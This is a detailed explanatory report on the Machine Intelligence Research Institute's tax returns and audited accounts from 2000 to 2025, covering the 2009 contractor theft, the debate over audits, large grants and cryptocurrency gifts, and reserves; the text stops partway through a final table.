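# MIRI's Tax Filings and Audited Accounts, 2000 to 2025

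## What the filings and accounts contain, and how to read them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a US charity that works on the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Its stated purpose is to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It took its present name in 2013. MIRI is a Georgia nonprofit corporation that operates in California, and gifts, grants and investment income fund it. As a tax-exempt charity it must make its tax returns public, and it also publishes reports by outside accountants. Together these documents give a financial history of one of the oldest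 organisations in its field.

### The two kinds of document

Form 990 is the return that a tax-exempt organisation files each year with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In it the charity reports what it received, spent, owned and owed, who governed it, and what it paid its leaders. Very small charities can file a shorter version. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI's page in a database of charity filings run by the US news organisation ProPublica, gives the thresholds as $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets. An officer signs the return under penalty of perjury, but it includes no auditor's opinion. MIRI's chief financial officer signed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 on 7 November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended. Because of such delays, the newest year is often missing from the public record.

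The returns are easy to find. An older copy of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page has a Form 990 for every year from 2000 to 2022. ProPublica has the documents from 2001 onwards and also lists the main figures from 2010 onwards. MIRI's 2024 return also refers readers to the IRS website and to GuideStar, another directory of charity filings.

The accountants' reports begin with 2012. The current version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* page lists those for 2012 to 2015 as reviews and those from 2016 on as audits. In a review, an independent accountant questions management and analyses the figures for anything that looks wrong, which gives only limited assurance. In an audit, the accountant also tests the evidence behind the figures and gives an opinion on whether the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the organisation's finances. "Material" means large enough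 to influence a reasonable reader. The auditors work from samples and describe their assurance as high but not absolute. They also warn that fraud is harder to detect than error, because the people responsible may forge documents or collude.

### The parts of Form 990

Part VIII of the form covers revenue. For 2024, MIRI reported $595,907 in contributions, $619,340 in dividends, interest and similar income, $274,675 in net gains on assets it sold, and $44,991 in other income, for a total of $1,534,913.

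Part IX lists expenses by kind (salaries, rent, travel) and by function. MIRI spent $6,508,701 in 2024 and assigned $5,007,867 of it to programmes, $1,478,404 to management and $22,430 to fundraising. The split by function is less exact than the total because management divides up salaries by estimating where employees' time and effort went, according to MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024.

Part X is the balance sheet. A charity's net assets, the usual measure of its reserves, are what it owns minus what it owes. At the end of 2024 MIRI had assets of $16,493,789 and liabilities of $1,251,574, which left net assets of $15,242,215. About $1.14 million of the liabilities was future rent on an office lease. Net assets include more than cash. MIRI held $2.2 million in cash, and most of its other assets were investments.

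MIRI also could not spend all of its net assets freely. Donors can restrict when or for what a gift may be spent, and accountants count restricted money separately within net assets. At the end of 2024, MIRI had $8,990,523 without donor restrictions and $6,251,692 with them. When MIRI meets a donor's condition, or the date the donor set arrives, the money moves from restricted to unrestricted net assets. In 2024 MIRI moved $3,066,425 this way and took in only $310,550 of new restricted money. The transfer does not change the total, because the gift already counted as revenue when MIRI first recorded it. A large gift can therefore produce a big surplus in one year and deficits in the years when MIRI spends it.

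Part VI covers governance, including the size of the board (five voting members at the end of 2024, three of them independent), conflicts of interest, written policies and how the board sets pay. On line 5 the charity must say whether it became aware during the year of a "significant diversion" of its assets, which includes theft. This line is relevant to the loss that SIAI reported for 2009.

Part VII lists people and their pay. The main column gives reportable compensation, which is the pay shown on a person's US tax forms for the calendar year, and a second column estimates other compensation. The charity must list all current directors and officers, paid or unpaid, and "key employees", a category the IRS defines. Other employees appear only if they are among the five best paid and earned more than $100,000, so a person can drop off the list while still employed.

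The attached Schedule J breaks down the pay of anyone whose total exceeds $150,000 into base salary, bonus, other reportable pay, retirement contributions and untaxed benefits. Schedule O is for explanations in the charity's own words. In its 2024 Schedule O, MIRI wrote that its board had compared salaries with industry data and that members with a conflict of interest had stayed out of the discussion and the vote.

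Schedule A contains the test of whether an organisation has broad enough support to count as a public charity. Public support must usually make up at least one third of total support over five years. Gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of total support. MIRI's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $18,068,990, so the limit was about $361,000 per donor. After excluding $4,378,600 in gifts above the limit, MIRI reported public support of $11,948,884, or 66.13% of the total, about twice the usual threshold.

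Schedule A is a poor guide to how much a charity raised because charities leave "unusual grants" out of it. For 2021, MIRI reported $5.3 million on Schedule A but $25.8 million in contributions on that year's return.

### Revenue, expenses and net assets, 2010 to 2025

The figures up to 2024 come from MIRI's Forms 990, as extracted by ProPublica, whose list ends that year. The 2025 figures come from the audit in MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed on 15 July 2026.

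| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end | Source |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | --- |
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $439,831 | Form 990 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 | $430,443 | Form 990 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $752,290 | Form 990 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | Form 990 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | Form 990 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | Form 990 |
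| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | Form 990 |
| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | Form 990 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | Form 990 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | Form 990 |
| 2020 | $7,839,756 | $7,715,556 | $9,558,726 | Form 990 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $6,805,494 | $29,612,703 | Form 990 |
| 2022 | $1,906,891 | $5,329,275 | $23,759,962 | Form 990 |
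| 2023 | $1,863,044 | $6,882,810 | $19,657,902 | Form 990 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $6,508,701 | $15,242,215 | Form 990 |
| 2025 | $4,582,028 | $7,655,642 | $12,369,862 | Audit |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others. The audited revenue for 2025 includes $410,584 in unrealised gains (increases in the value of investments that MIRI had not sold), which Form 990 excludes from revenue. MIRI also added $201,261 to its opening balance that year, when it adopted a new accounting rule and began valuing its cryptocurrency at market prices. The 2024 closing balance plus 2025 revenue minus expenses therefore falls short of the 2025 closing balance by that amount.

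### From the audit to the tax return: 2024

For 2024 the audit puts MIRI's revenue at $2,065,433 and the Form 990 puts it at $1,534,913. There is no error in either. The accounting rules and the tax form treat two items differently, and MIRI reconciles them in Schedule D of the return:

1. Start with the audited revenue of $2,065,433.
2. Subtract $558,101 in unrealised gains on investments, which leaves $1,507,332.
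3. Add $27,581 in investment management fees. The auditors deducted these from investment income, whereas MIRI reported them as an expense on the tax return. The result is $1,534,913.

Adding the $27,581 in fees to the audited expenses of $6,481,120 gives the return's total of $6,508,701. The fees raise revenue and expenses equally, so they don't affect the deficit. The unrealised gains do affect it, and they have to be included again when calculating net assets.

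MIRI's net assets fell by $4,415,687 in 2024, from $19,657,902 to $15,242,215. The audit shows a loss of the same amount because it counts unrealised gains as revenue. The Form 990 leaves those gains, $558,101, out of revenue, so its figure for revenue less expenses is lower, at −$4,973,788.

### Why the deficit and the fall in reserves differ

The adjustment increased MIRI's net assets modestly in 2024 but reduced them substantially in 2022. MIRI's 2022 return shows revenue of $1,906,891 and expenses of $5,329,275, a deficit of $3,422,384. Net assets fell by $5,852,741, from $29,612,703 to $23,759,962, so the deficit alone understates the decline by $2.43 million.

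The gap was caused by a fall in the value of MIRI's investments. MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024), which covers 2023, lists an unrealised loss of $2,430,345 in its comparative column for 2022. That explains all but $12 of the gap. Another firm had audited the 2022 accounts and given them a clean opinion, and the new auditors found the comparative column consistent with those accounts.

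MIRI had neither spent this money nor sold investments at a loss. At the end of 2022 its holdings were still worth $431,379 more than their cost, so the fall had wiped out most of a paper gain of about $2.9 million from earlier years. Some of it came back in 2023, when MIRI recorded an unrealised gain of $910,574. Net assets fell by $4.10 million that year, against a Form 990 deficit of $5.02 million. (The 2023 figures do not match perfectly: after the investment gain there is still a difference of $7,132.)

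Donated office space also makes the audited figures differ from those on the tax return. The auditors count it as both a gift and an expense, while the tax form excludes it from both. In 2022 it was worth $32,530, exactly the difference between MIRI's audited expenses and the expenses on its return. Because it adds the same amount to revenue and expenses, it doesn't affect the fall in net assets.

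Throughout the table, revenue less expenses is the better guide to whether MIRI's income covered its spending, and net assets show what it had left. Even in an ordinary year, the change in net assets can differ widely from revenue less expenses. In 2019, MIRI spent $1.29 million more than it took in, but its net assets fell by only $0.29 million.

### Limits of the sources

ProPublica extracts no figures for the years before 2010, so anyone interested in SIAI's first decade has to get them from the returns. It also warns that its data may be missing amended returns.

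The figures for a given year can change from one audit to the next. Revenue and expenses for 2023 are each $23,556 lower in MIRI's 2024 accounts than in its 2023 accounts, apparently because the auditors started deducting investment costs from investment income. The loss for 2023 is the same in both.

A clean audit is evidence that the totals in MIRI's accounts are sound, but only indirect evidence that MIRI would catch someone stealing from it. The auditors study internal controls, such as who can approve payments and who checks them, in order to plan their tests, and they state that they give no opinion on whether those controls work.

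The auditors give no opinion on the value of the research. MIRI describes its own achievements on the Form 990, and for 2024 it listed media appearances and papers on AI governance. The notes to the accounts are even less informative. In the 2024 notes, MIRI described its work as the study of the "mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior" and did not mention governance or the media, although it had spent $1.76 million on outreach.

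## The theft reported in the 2009 filing

SIAI reported in its 2009 tax return that a contractor had misappropriated $118,803. The sum was large for an organisation that depended on a few donors and held only a few months' spending in reserve.

### SIAI's finances from 2002 to 2009

In *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a reader of LessWrong, the online rationality forum that SIAI had founded, rebuilt SIAI's accounts in a spreadsheet from its filings for 2002 to 2009. The author had no affiliation with SIAI and had never donated to it, but decided to donate while doing the work, and the tone is friendly. The filings vary in detail because SIAI used the shorter Form 990-EZ for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008.

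SIAI ended 2004 with about $32,000. Its income began to grow quickly in 2006, when large donors began giving. Three people supplied most of the donations in 2007. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert F. Zahra Jr gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000.

SIAI still relied heavily on Thiel a few years later. In an early 2011 interview, SIAI staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that SIAI had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel had given $250,000 of that, they said, which was between 36% and 50% of the total.

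The other notable source was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on emerging technologies that SIAI started in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The 2007 event cost $101,577. SIAI began charging for admission and accepting sponsors in 2008. By 2010 the Summit was bringing in more than it cost, but SIAI's staff told Karnofsky that the surplus was slight, so it could not have replaced a major donor or rebuilt the reserves quickly.

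*SIAI—An Examination* reports that SIAI ran a surplus in every year except 2008, when it seems to have spent some of the previous year's surplus. Its assets still would not have covered a year of spending at its current rate, and the author advised it to save a full year's reserves.

The author also found an error in the returns. SIAI should, by the author's calculation, have started 2006 with the $165,284 carried over from 2005, but the 2006 return opens with $95,105, which is $70,179 (42%) less. The author attributes the difference to programme expenses that SIAI left out of the 2005 balance. SIAI estimated those expenses at $72,000 elsewhere in the 2005 return, which is close to the missing amount, and the later returns follow on from the lower balance. This explanation is plausible but doesn't fully reconcile the balances, because the two amounts don't match exactly. Nothing connects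 the mismatch with the theft, though it suggests that SIAI's bookkeeping was weak several years earlier.

### What SIAI reported

In the 2009 return, SIAI described the loss as "Misappropriation of assets, by a contractor" and said that a lawsuit had been filed to seek restitution. It did not explain how the contractor had taken the money.

The question on Form 990 about significant diversions covers any unauthorised use of a charity's assets, whether by an employee, a contractor or an outsider. The IRS treats a diversion as significant if the total exceeds the smallest of three amounts: $250,000, 5% of the year's gross receipts, or 5% of total assets at the end of the year. The charity must count the full loss, before any insurance payment or restitution. A charity that answers yes must explain what happened in Schedule O, without naming the person responsible.

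SIAI's loss was far above the threshold. Its chief operating officer told Karnofsky that gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, and 5% of that is about $31,600. The theft was nearly four times as large, or 18.8% of the year's receipts, and almost as much as Thiel had given in 2007.

The theft had an even greater effect on SIAI's reserves. According to ProPublica's figures, SIAI ended 2010 with net assets of $439,831 after a surplus of $270,229, so it must have started the year with about $169,600. Without the theft of $118,803, it would have had about $288,400. The theft therefore reduced its reserves by an estimated 41%, assuming that SIAI wrote off the whole loss in 2009 and made no other adjustment to its balance in 2010. The reserves would have been thin even without the theft. At SIAI's 2010 rate of spending, they would have lasted a little over five months instead of about three.

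An earlier draft of the LessWrong study, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), concluded that SIAI's assets would have grown again in 2009 if not for the theft.

### The criminal case

Police made an arrest in December 2009. An early police report put the loss at $51,000, less than half of what SIAI later gave in its return, most likely because SIAI found more missing money when it went through its records. A commenter on *SIAI Fundraising* reached the same conclusion. The comment thread also describes an email that Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president, sent to supporters in December. Vassar wrote that SIAI had trusted the person, who had taken advantage of it, and that the pending legal action limited what he could tell them. At least some donors therefore heard about the theft well before the tax return became public.

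It is unclear what SIAI meant by "suit". A commenter on *SIAI—An Examination* who knew about the board's arrangements wrote that SIAI had pressed criminal charges instead of bringing a civil suit, to deter others from doing the same. The two accounts may be compatible, because a criminal court can order a convicted defendant to repay the victim, so whoever completed the return may have used "suit" loosely to mean the prosecution.

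Another LessWrong commenter remembered Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director in 2011, writing in 2011 or 2012 that the case was still ongoing, with a trial scheduled. Someone else believed that most of the money had not been returned. No later public record shows how the case ended or whether SIAI recovered anything.

The later tax returns contain no obvious sign of a large repayment. In ProPublica's revenue breakdowns for 2010, 2011 and 2012, all revenue comes from donations, programme income, investment income and asset sales, with nothing listed under "other revenue". From 2013 to 2022, "other revenue" never exceeds $17,186 in a year. This is weak evidence against a large repayment, since SIAI could have recorded one under another heading or deducted it from expenses.

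### What went wrong, and what SIAI changed

The contractor's job required access to SIAI's money, and according to one commenter, nobody else had comparable access. This is a common weakness in small organisations, because if the same person can make payments and record them, there may be nobody else to notice a false entry. SIAI had only four full-time employees when Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011, so it would have had trouble dividing the work among several people.

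After the theft, SIAI limited account access to the president and the chief operating officer. Board members could view bank transactions online at any time and reviewed them at monthly meetings, according to a commenter on *SIAI—An Examination* who admitted to not knowing all the details. Three of the board's five members were now major recent donors, who had an obvious interest in where the money went. These measures addressed the failure fairly directly, although reviewing past transactions mostly helps to catch a theft early rather than prevent one.

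One reader asked SIAI to publish the police report and the contractor's contract, and argued that it was embarrassing for an organisation devoted to preventing catastrophe to fall victim to such an ordinary risk. Another worried that if someone could steal from SIAI's bank account, someone might also steal dangerous AI code. A third agreed that one failure of internal controls is evidence that there will be others, but pointed out that SIAI kept its AI research separate from its other activities and guarded it more closely. The concern was largely hypothetical in 2011 because SIAI was not yet building AI systems.

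### The dispute of 2012

The theft came up again in May 2012 in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of SIAI's arguments and organisational record. In one part, which a reader reposted for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, Karnofsky asked whether SIAI was "the kind of organization we want to bet on". Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely conceded the criticisms of SIAI's past competence. Karnofsky counted this in SIAI's favour, as a sign that the new leadership would try to fix the problems.

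The contractor's theft mattered to Karnofsky because he was judging the team as a whole. He had told SIAI's staff in 2011 that his opinion depended heavily on whether they had unusual insight, ability and general rationality, and in 2012 he added that a broader mission called for a more impressive organisation. Yudkowsky answered that finding the right mathematical problems and managing a nonprofit are different skills. He said he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to get others to do it. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it is less helpful to a donor, whose money has to pass through the organisation before it pays for any research.

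Muehlhauser published a long reply to Karnofsky in July, and a reader raised the subject of audits in the comments. The reader had described the theft to a friend who studied accounting, and the friend first asked whether an outside accountant audited SIAI's books. When it appeared that none did, the friend said he would never donate to such an organisation and advised the reader not to either.

Muehlhauser agreed that SIAI should have an audit but said it was not ready for one. An outside accountant already prepared its tax returns, and SIAI was interviewing bookkeepers who would get its records ready for an audit. He invited worried donors to earmark gifts for the bookkeeping and the audit, and promised to personally make sure that SIAI spent the money on nothing else. He thought most charities of SIAI's size went without an audit because of the expense, but said he might be wrong and would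 like to see statistics.

Yudkowsky added that SIAI had recently passed an IRS audit. That should have reassured donors about its tax compliance, but an IRS audit does not provide an independent opinion on the accounts. An independent audit might also have missed the contractor's theft, since auditors test only samples of transactions. Having a second person check the bank statements each month might well have been more effective and cost far less.

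The two men also argued that SIAI deserved some credit for reporting the theft. Muehlhauser said he knew of another charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody, because its donors would have punished it for the loss and given it no credit for honesty. He expected donors to treat SIAI the same way. Yudkowsky said the board had explicitly discussed this risk and chose to disclose the theft anyway, partly because it didn't want to have secrets that someone could expose and partly because it felt it owed donors the truth. He had also read that people who embezzle from nonprofits typically move from one to the next until a victim is willing to report them.

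SIAI had less choice about disclosing the theft than this account implies. It had to report a loss of that size on Form 990, which an officer signs under penalty of perjury. But the form did not require SIAI to email its supporters or go to the police, and Muehlhauser's example suggests that some charities ignore the reporting requirement. When one reader objected that other charities' dishonesty was no excuse for SIAI, Muehlhauser replied that he had not meant to avoid accountability for the theft, only to lament the likely penalty for reporting it.

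### From reviews to audits

The first published accountant's report covers 2012, the year of this exchange, but it was only a review. People had asked for an audit, but the first one covers the 2016 accounts. There is no published report for 2009, 2010 or 2011, so the figure of $118,803 rests on SIAI's own accounts.

In the 2012 discussion, Yudkowsky had said that the IRS standard was to start having audits once donations reached $2 million a year. The $2 million threshold actually comes from California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004, which requires a charity that has to register in the state to get an independent audit for any year in which its gross revenue is $2 million or more. The test counts all revenue, not just donations, except government money that the charity must already account for to the government. A separate federal audit requirement applies to organisations that spend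 large amounts of federal grant money.

The California rule is probably the main reason that MIRI's audits began when they did. MIRI's revenue first passed $2 million in 2016, when it reached $2.36 million, and MIRI lists its first auditor's report for that year. Donations alone came to $2,277,661, so MIRI had also passed the threshold as Yudkowsky described it. The rule can't explain the earlier reviews, because SIAI's revenue in 2012 was only $1.63 million. The theft and the criticism that followed are a likely cause of those reviews, since Muehlhauser had promised outside scrutiny that year. Both explanations are inferences from the timing.

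MIRI kept commissioning audits after its reported revenue fell back below $2 million in 2022. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) and *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) both cover years in which the tax return showed revenue below $2 million. The choice looks voluntary, though this is clearest for 2022, when revenue was $1.91 million on the tax return and lower still after investment losses. Unrealised gains then lifted revenue in the audited accounts to about $2.8 million in 2023 and $2.07 million in 2024. MIRI also had reason to continue because by then it held more than $15 million in reserves, much more than SIAI had in 2009, and a return to reviews would have given donors less assurance about that money.

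## The large grants and cryptocurrency gifts, 2017 to 2021

MIRI's revenue rose from $2.36 million in 2016 to $25.56 million in 2021. MIRI received 76% of the revenue it reported for 2010 to 2024 in the five years from 2017 to 2021, including 39% in 2021 alone. Nearly all of it was contributions. Most of the money came from a few cryptocurrency holders and from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

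Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, but the public copy omits the donors' names. The table therefore compares the contributions in ProPublica's data with gifts that MIRI or the funders announced. The Open Philanthropy column is an estimate of what MIRI received each year, based on the terms of the grants and MIRI's statements about instalments.

| Year | Contributions | Open Philanthropy (estimate) | Announced large crypto gifts | Everything else |
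| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 2016 | $2.28m | $0.50m | – | $1.78m |
| 2017 | $5.85m | $1.25m | $1.01m | $3.59m |
| 2018 | $5.52m | $1.25m | – | $4.27m |
| 2019 | $4.55m | $2.84m | – | $1.71m |
| 2020 | $7.63m | $4.91m | – | $2.72m |
| 2021 | $25.77m | $3.85m | $20.46m | $1.46m |

Announced gifts account for almost all of the money MIRI received in 2021, but very little of what it received in 2018. The "Everything else" figure for 2017 includes a large donation from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

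### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called "strong reservations about MIRI's research". It was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. It also worried that a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy followed this with a general support grant of $3,750,000 over three years. It gave two main reasons for increasing its funding sooner than expected. First, an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. Second, it had made several more grants in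 the field by then, so it was less concerned about appearing to single MIRI out.

Taking all its advisers' views together, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, so the grant is poor evidence that Open Philanthropy expected the research to succeed.

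Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its annual payment of $1.25 million was 59% of MIRI's spending in 2017 but 34% in 2018, because MIRI was growing quickly. Open Philanthropy added a two-year grant in February 2019 and increased it to a total of $2,652,500 that November. By the estimate in the table, its share of MIRI's spending rose to about 47% that year.

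The 2020 grant was the largest, at $7,703,750, and came with the shortest explanation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before, and that it had based the amount on the combined judgements of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. In its public write-up, it gave no specific reason for funding MIRI at several times the 2017 rate.

MIRI (2020) announced the two-year grant in April. About $1.06 million from the 2019 grant was also due in 2020, which brought Open Philanthropy's support to an average of $4.38 million a year. MIRI expected this to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. It spent $14.5 million over the two years, so the forecast was accurate.

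Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, was originally going to provide $1.46 million of the 2020 grant through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures lists a grant of $6,243,750 for the rest. Open Philanthropy later decided against the partnership, and other funders provided the $1.46 million instead.

### When MIRI counted the grants as revenue

A charity can record a multi-year grant all at once or as the money arrives. MIRI's contributions for 2020 totaled $7,629,217, which is $74,533 less than that year's grant alone, so MIRI did not count the whole grant at once. The total also had to include money from other donors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another charity in the field, had awarded MIRI $300,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, $100,000.

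MIRI probably treated the 2017 grant the same way. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), it expected an instalment of $1.25 million the following year, a third of the grant. If MIRI had counted the full $3.75 million in 2017, only $2.10 million of that year's contributions would have come from other donors. One Ethereum investor gave $1.01 million of that, which would leave $1.09 million from Buterin and everyone else. Donors other than Open Philanthropy had given about $1.78 million in 2016, and a fall of that size is hard to believe in a year when MIRI was attracting large new gifts.

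US accounting rules normally require a charity to record an unconditional promise in full when the donor makes it, so the later instalments were probably conditional. In the filings, Open Philanthropy's support is spread over several years of revenue, while the largest cryptocurrency gift appears entirely in 2021.

### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017 and 2018

On 30 May 2017 an Ethereum investor unexpectedly gave MIRI $1.01 million. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) described the gift as its largest single contribution at the time. Buterin gave later that year, during MIRI's fundraiser. MIRI's *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, credits him with $5,411,216, including any matching funds his gifts attracted. About $1.03 million of that is separate from his 2021 gift.

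MIRI's statements about the anonymous donors conflict. In May 2021 it wrote that the donor of its largest gift was the investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. In the current list of major donors on its transparency page, MIRI instead attributes the 2018 and 2021 gifts to one anonymous Ethereum investor and the 2017 gift to "a different" one. The explicit distinction looks like a correction, but MIRI doesn't explain the change.

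The size of the 2018 gift is unknown. The list includes donors who have given at least $500,000 in total, and this donor's 2021 gift was far above that, so the earlier one could have been small. According to Siviq, a website that extracts data from charity filings, MIRI reported $208,943 in noncash gifts for 2018. The donor therefore either gave less than that in cryptocurrency or sold the coins first and gave cash. Cryptocurrency received directly can account for very little of the $4.27 million that MIRI raised from sources other than Open Philanthropy that year.

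### The two gifts of May 2021

MIRI announced its two largest individual gifts together in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The anonymous investor gave the larger, 3,001 MKR, which MIRI sold for $15,592,829. MKR tokens carry voting rights in MakerDAO, a project that runs a cryptocurrency designed to hold a stable value. Buterin gave the other, 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159, on 12 May.

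MIRI attributes the larger gift to someone other than Buterin, and his listed total of $5.4 million is too small to include it. Some data aggregators mistakenly credit Buterin with it too.

The anonymous donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 would become available in 2025. In its newsletter, MIRI compared this arrangement to a multi-year grant. The annual allowance equaled between 36% and 47% of MIRI's spending in each of the four years.

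MIRI still counted the whole gift as revenue in 2021, which is the main reason the year stands out in the filings. If it had counted only the $2.5 million it could spend that year, its contributions would have been about $12.2 million instead of $25.8 million, which would still have been a record.

The restriction appears in the balance sheets. Intellispect, another site that extracts data from charity filings, shows $13,968,747 in donor-restricted net assets at the end of 2021, or 47% of MIRI's reserves. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research* gives a restricted balance of $11,580,012 at the end of 2022. The balance fell by $2.39 million, which is close to the annual allowance, and new restricted gifts could explain the difference.

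### The gifts missing from the public support test

The "unusual grants" that charities leave out of the public support test are large, unexpected gifts that would otherwise distort the result. Schedule A of MIRI's 2024 return gives only a total for each year, but the amount missing for 2021 is enough to identify the gifts:

1. Subtract the $5,307,865 that MIRI counted in the test for 2021 from the $25,771,321 in contributions on that year's return. The difference is $20,463,456.
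2. Subtract Buterin's gift of $4,378,159, which leaves $16,085,297.
3. Subtract four annual allowances of $2.5 million, for 2021 to 2024, which leaves $6,085,297.

The last figure exactly matches the time-restricted balance in MIRI's audited accounts for the end of 2024, so MIRI must have left out both gifts and nothing else.

The calculation also shows that MIRI valued the MKR at $16,085,297 on receipt, about $5,360 per token, and sold it for $492,468 less. ProPublica's data for 2021 lists a nearly equal net loss on asset sales, $495,133. The loss did not reduce the restricted balance, so it came out of MIRI's unrestricted funds. The restricted money due for release in 2025 was therefore $6.09 million in the accounts, rather than the $5.59 million that MIRI had announced.

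Leaving out the two gifts raised MIRI's public support in the 2024 test from roughly 35% to 66%. If the test had included both, total support would have been $38.5 million and the limit per private donor about $771,000. Only that much of each gift would have counted as public support, putting the result barely above the one-third threshold. MIRI would probably have kept its public charity status even with a slightly lower result, because a charity with at least 10% public support can still qualify on other evidence.

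MIRI treated Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant differently. The test includes all of MIRI's 2020 contributions, so MIRI did not class any of that year's grant money as unusual. It also cannot have applied the limit for private donors to the whole grant, because that would have excluded at least $7.3 million, and MIRI excluded only $4,378,600 for all donors combined. The limit does not apply to gifts from other publicly supported charities, so much of the grant probably reached MIRI through one, unless MIRI made a mistake on the schedule.

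### How MIRI accounts for cryptocurrency

Until the end of 2024, MIRI valued its cryptocurrency at cost less impairment. For a donated coin, "cost" means its market value on the day MIRI received it. MIRI had to write the coin down and record a loss if the price then fell, but it couldn't record a gain until it sold the coin. The accounts could therefore understate the cryptocurrency's value, sometimes by a lot.

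Under the standard it adopted on 1 January 2025, MIRI records its cryptocurrency at fair value instead. It revalues its holdings at each reporting date and counts the change as a gain or loss for the year. The switch added $201,261 to the coins' previous recorded value of $136,083, which was about 40% of their fair value of $337,344.

The $201,261 did not count as revenue for 2025, because the gain belonged to earlier years. During 2025 MIRI received another $118,510 in cryptocurrency and sold $127,659, and under the new method it recorded a loss of $131,059 on the coins it kept. It ended the year with $196,385 in cryptocurrency, nearly all of it in 979,542 lumens, the currency of the Stellar payment network. Under the old rules, most of the fall in the lumens' price would have gone unrecorded, because they were still worth more than they had cost.

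These amounts are small because MIRI did not keep the 2021 gifts in cryptocurrency. By the end of that year its assets were almost entirely cash and publicly traded securities, so it must have sold Buterin's ether as well as the MKR. The MKR accounts for all but $2,665 of the year's net loss on asset sales, which suggests that MIRI sold the ether for about what it was worth when received. Selling quickly protected MIRI's reserves from later falls in crypto prices, though donors could still have less to give after a fall.

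### Dependence on a few donors

Open Philanthropy's grants of 2017, 2019 and 2020, the $1.01 million gift of 2017 and the two gifts of May 2021 total about $35.6 million, or 72% of the contributions MIRI reported for 2017 to 2021. They came from three or four donors, depending on whether the anonymous investors of 2017 and 2021 were the same person. MIRI has had 4,813 contributors in its history. It had depended on Peter Thiel in its early years as SIAI, and in this period it depended on a slightly larger group with much more money.

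Contributions fell by 94% in 2022, to $1.60 million, and declined further to $0.60 million in 2024. The drop was partly MIRI's choice. MIRI explained in *MIRI's 2024 end of year update* (2024) that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because the support it received in 2020 and 2021, together with scaled-back research plans, had left it with enough money. The low figures are therefore weak evidence that donors had lost interest, but they show how little MIRI received when it ran no formal fundraiser and no major donor stepped in.

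MIRI's next fundraiser, in December 2025, had a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had offered to match donations, added $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) noted that crypto-linked donors had given substantial amounts in past boom years, and that the weak market in late 2025 may have reduced their giving. Having several such donors offers limited protection, since a fall in crypto prices affects them all at once.

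In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. This was probably the "different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor" whom MIRI's transparency page lists for 2026. The page seems to rank donors roughly by size, and it lists this one between Buterin, at $5.4 million, and Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, at $1.6 million. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz, whose fortune had also backed Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. Together the two gifts were almost four times what the fundraiser had raised.

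## How the money was spent, and what staff were paid

MIRI's net assets fell by 58%, from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. Over those four years it spent $26.4 million, moved most of its programme spending from research to outreach, and tripled the pay of its best-known employee.

### How long the reserves would last

Dividing net assets by the year's spending gives a rough idea of how long MIRI could have kept spending at that rate with no new income.

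| End of year | Net assets | Spending that year | Years covered |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
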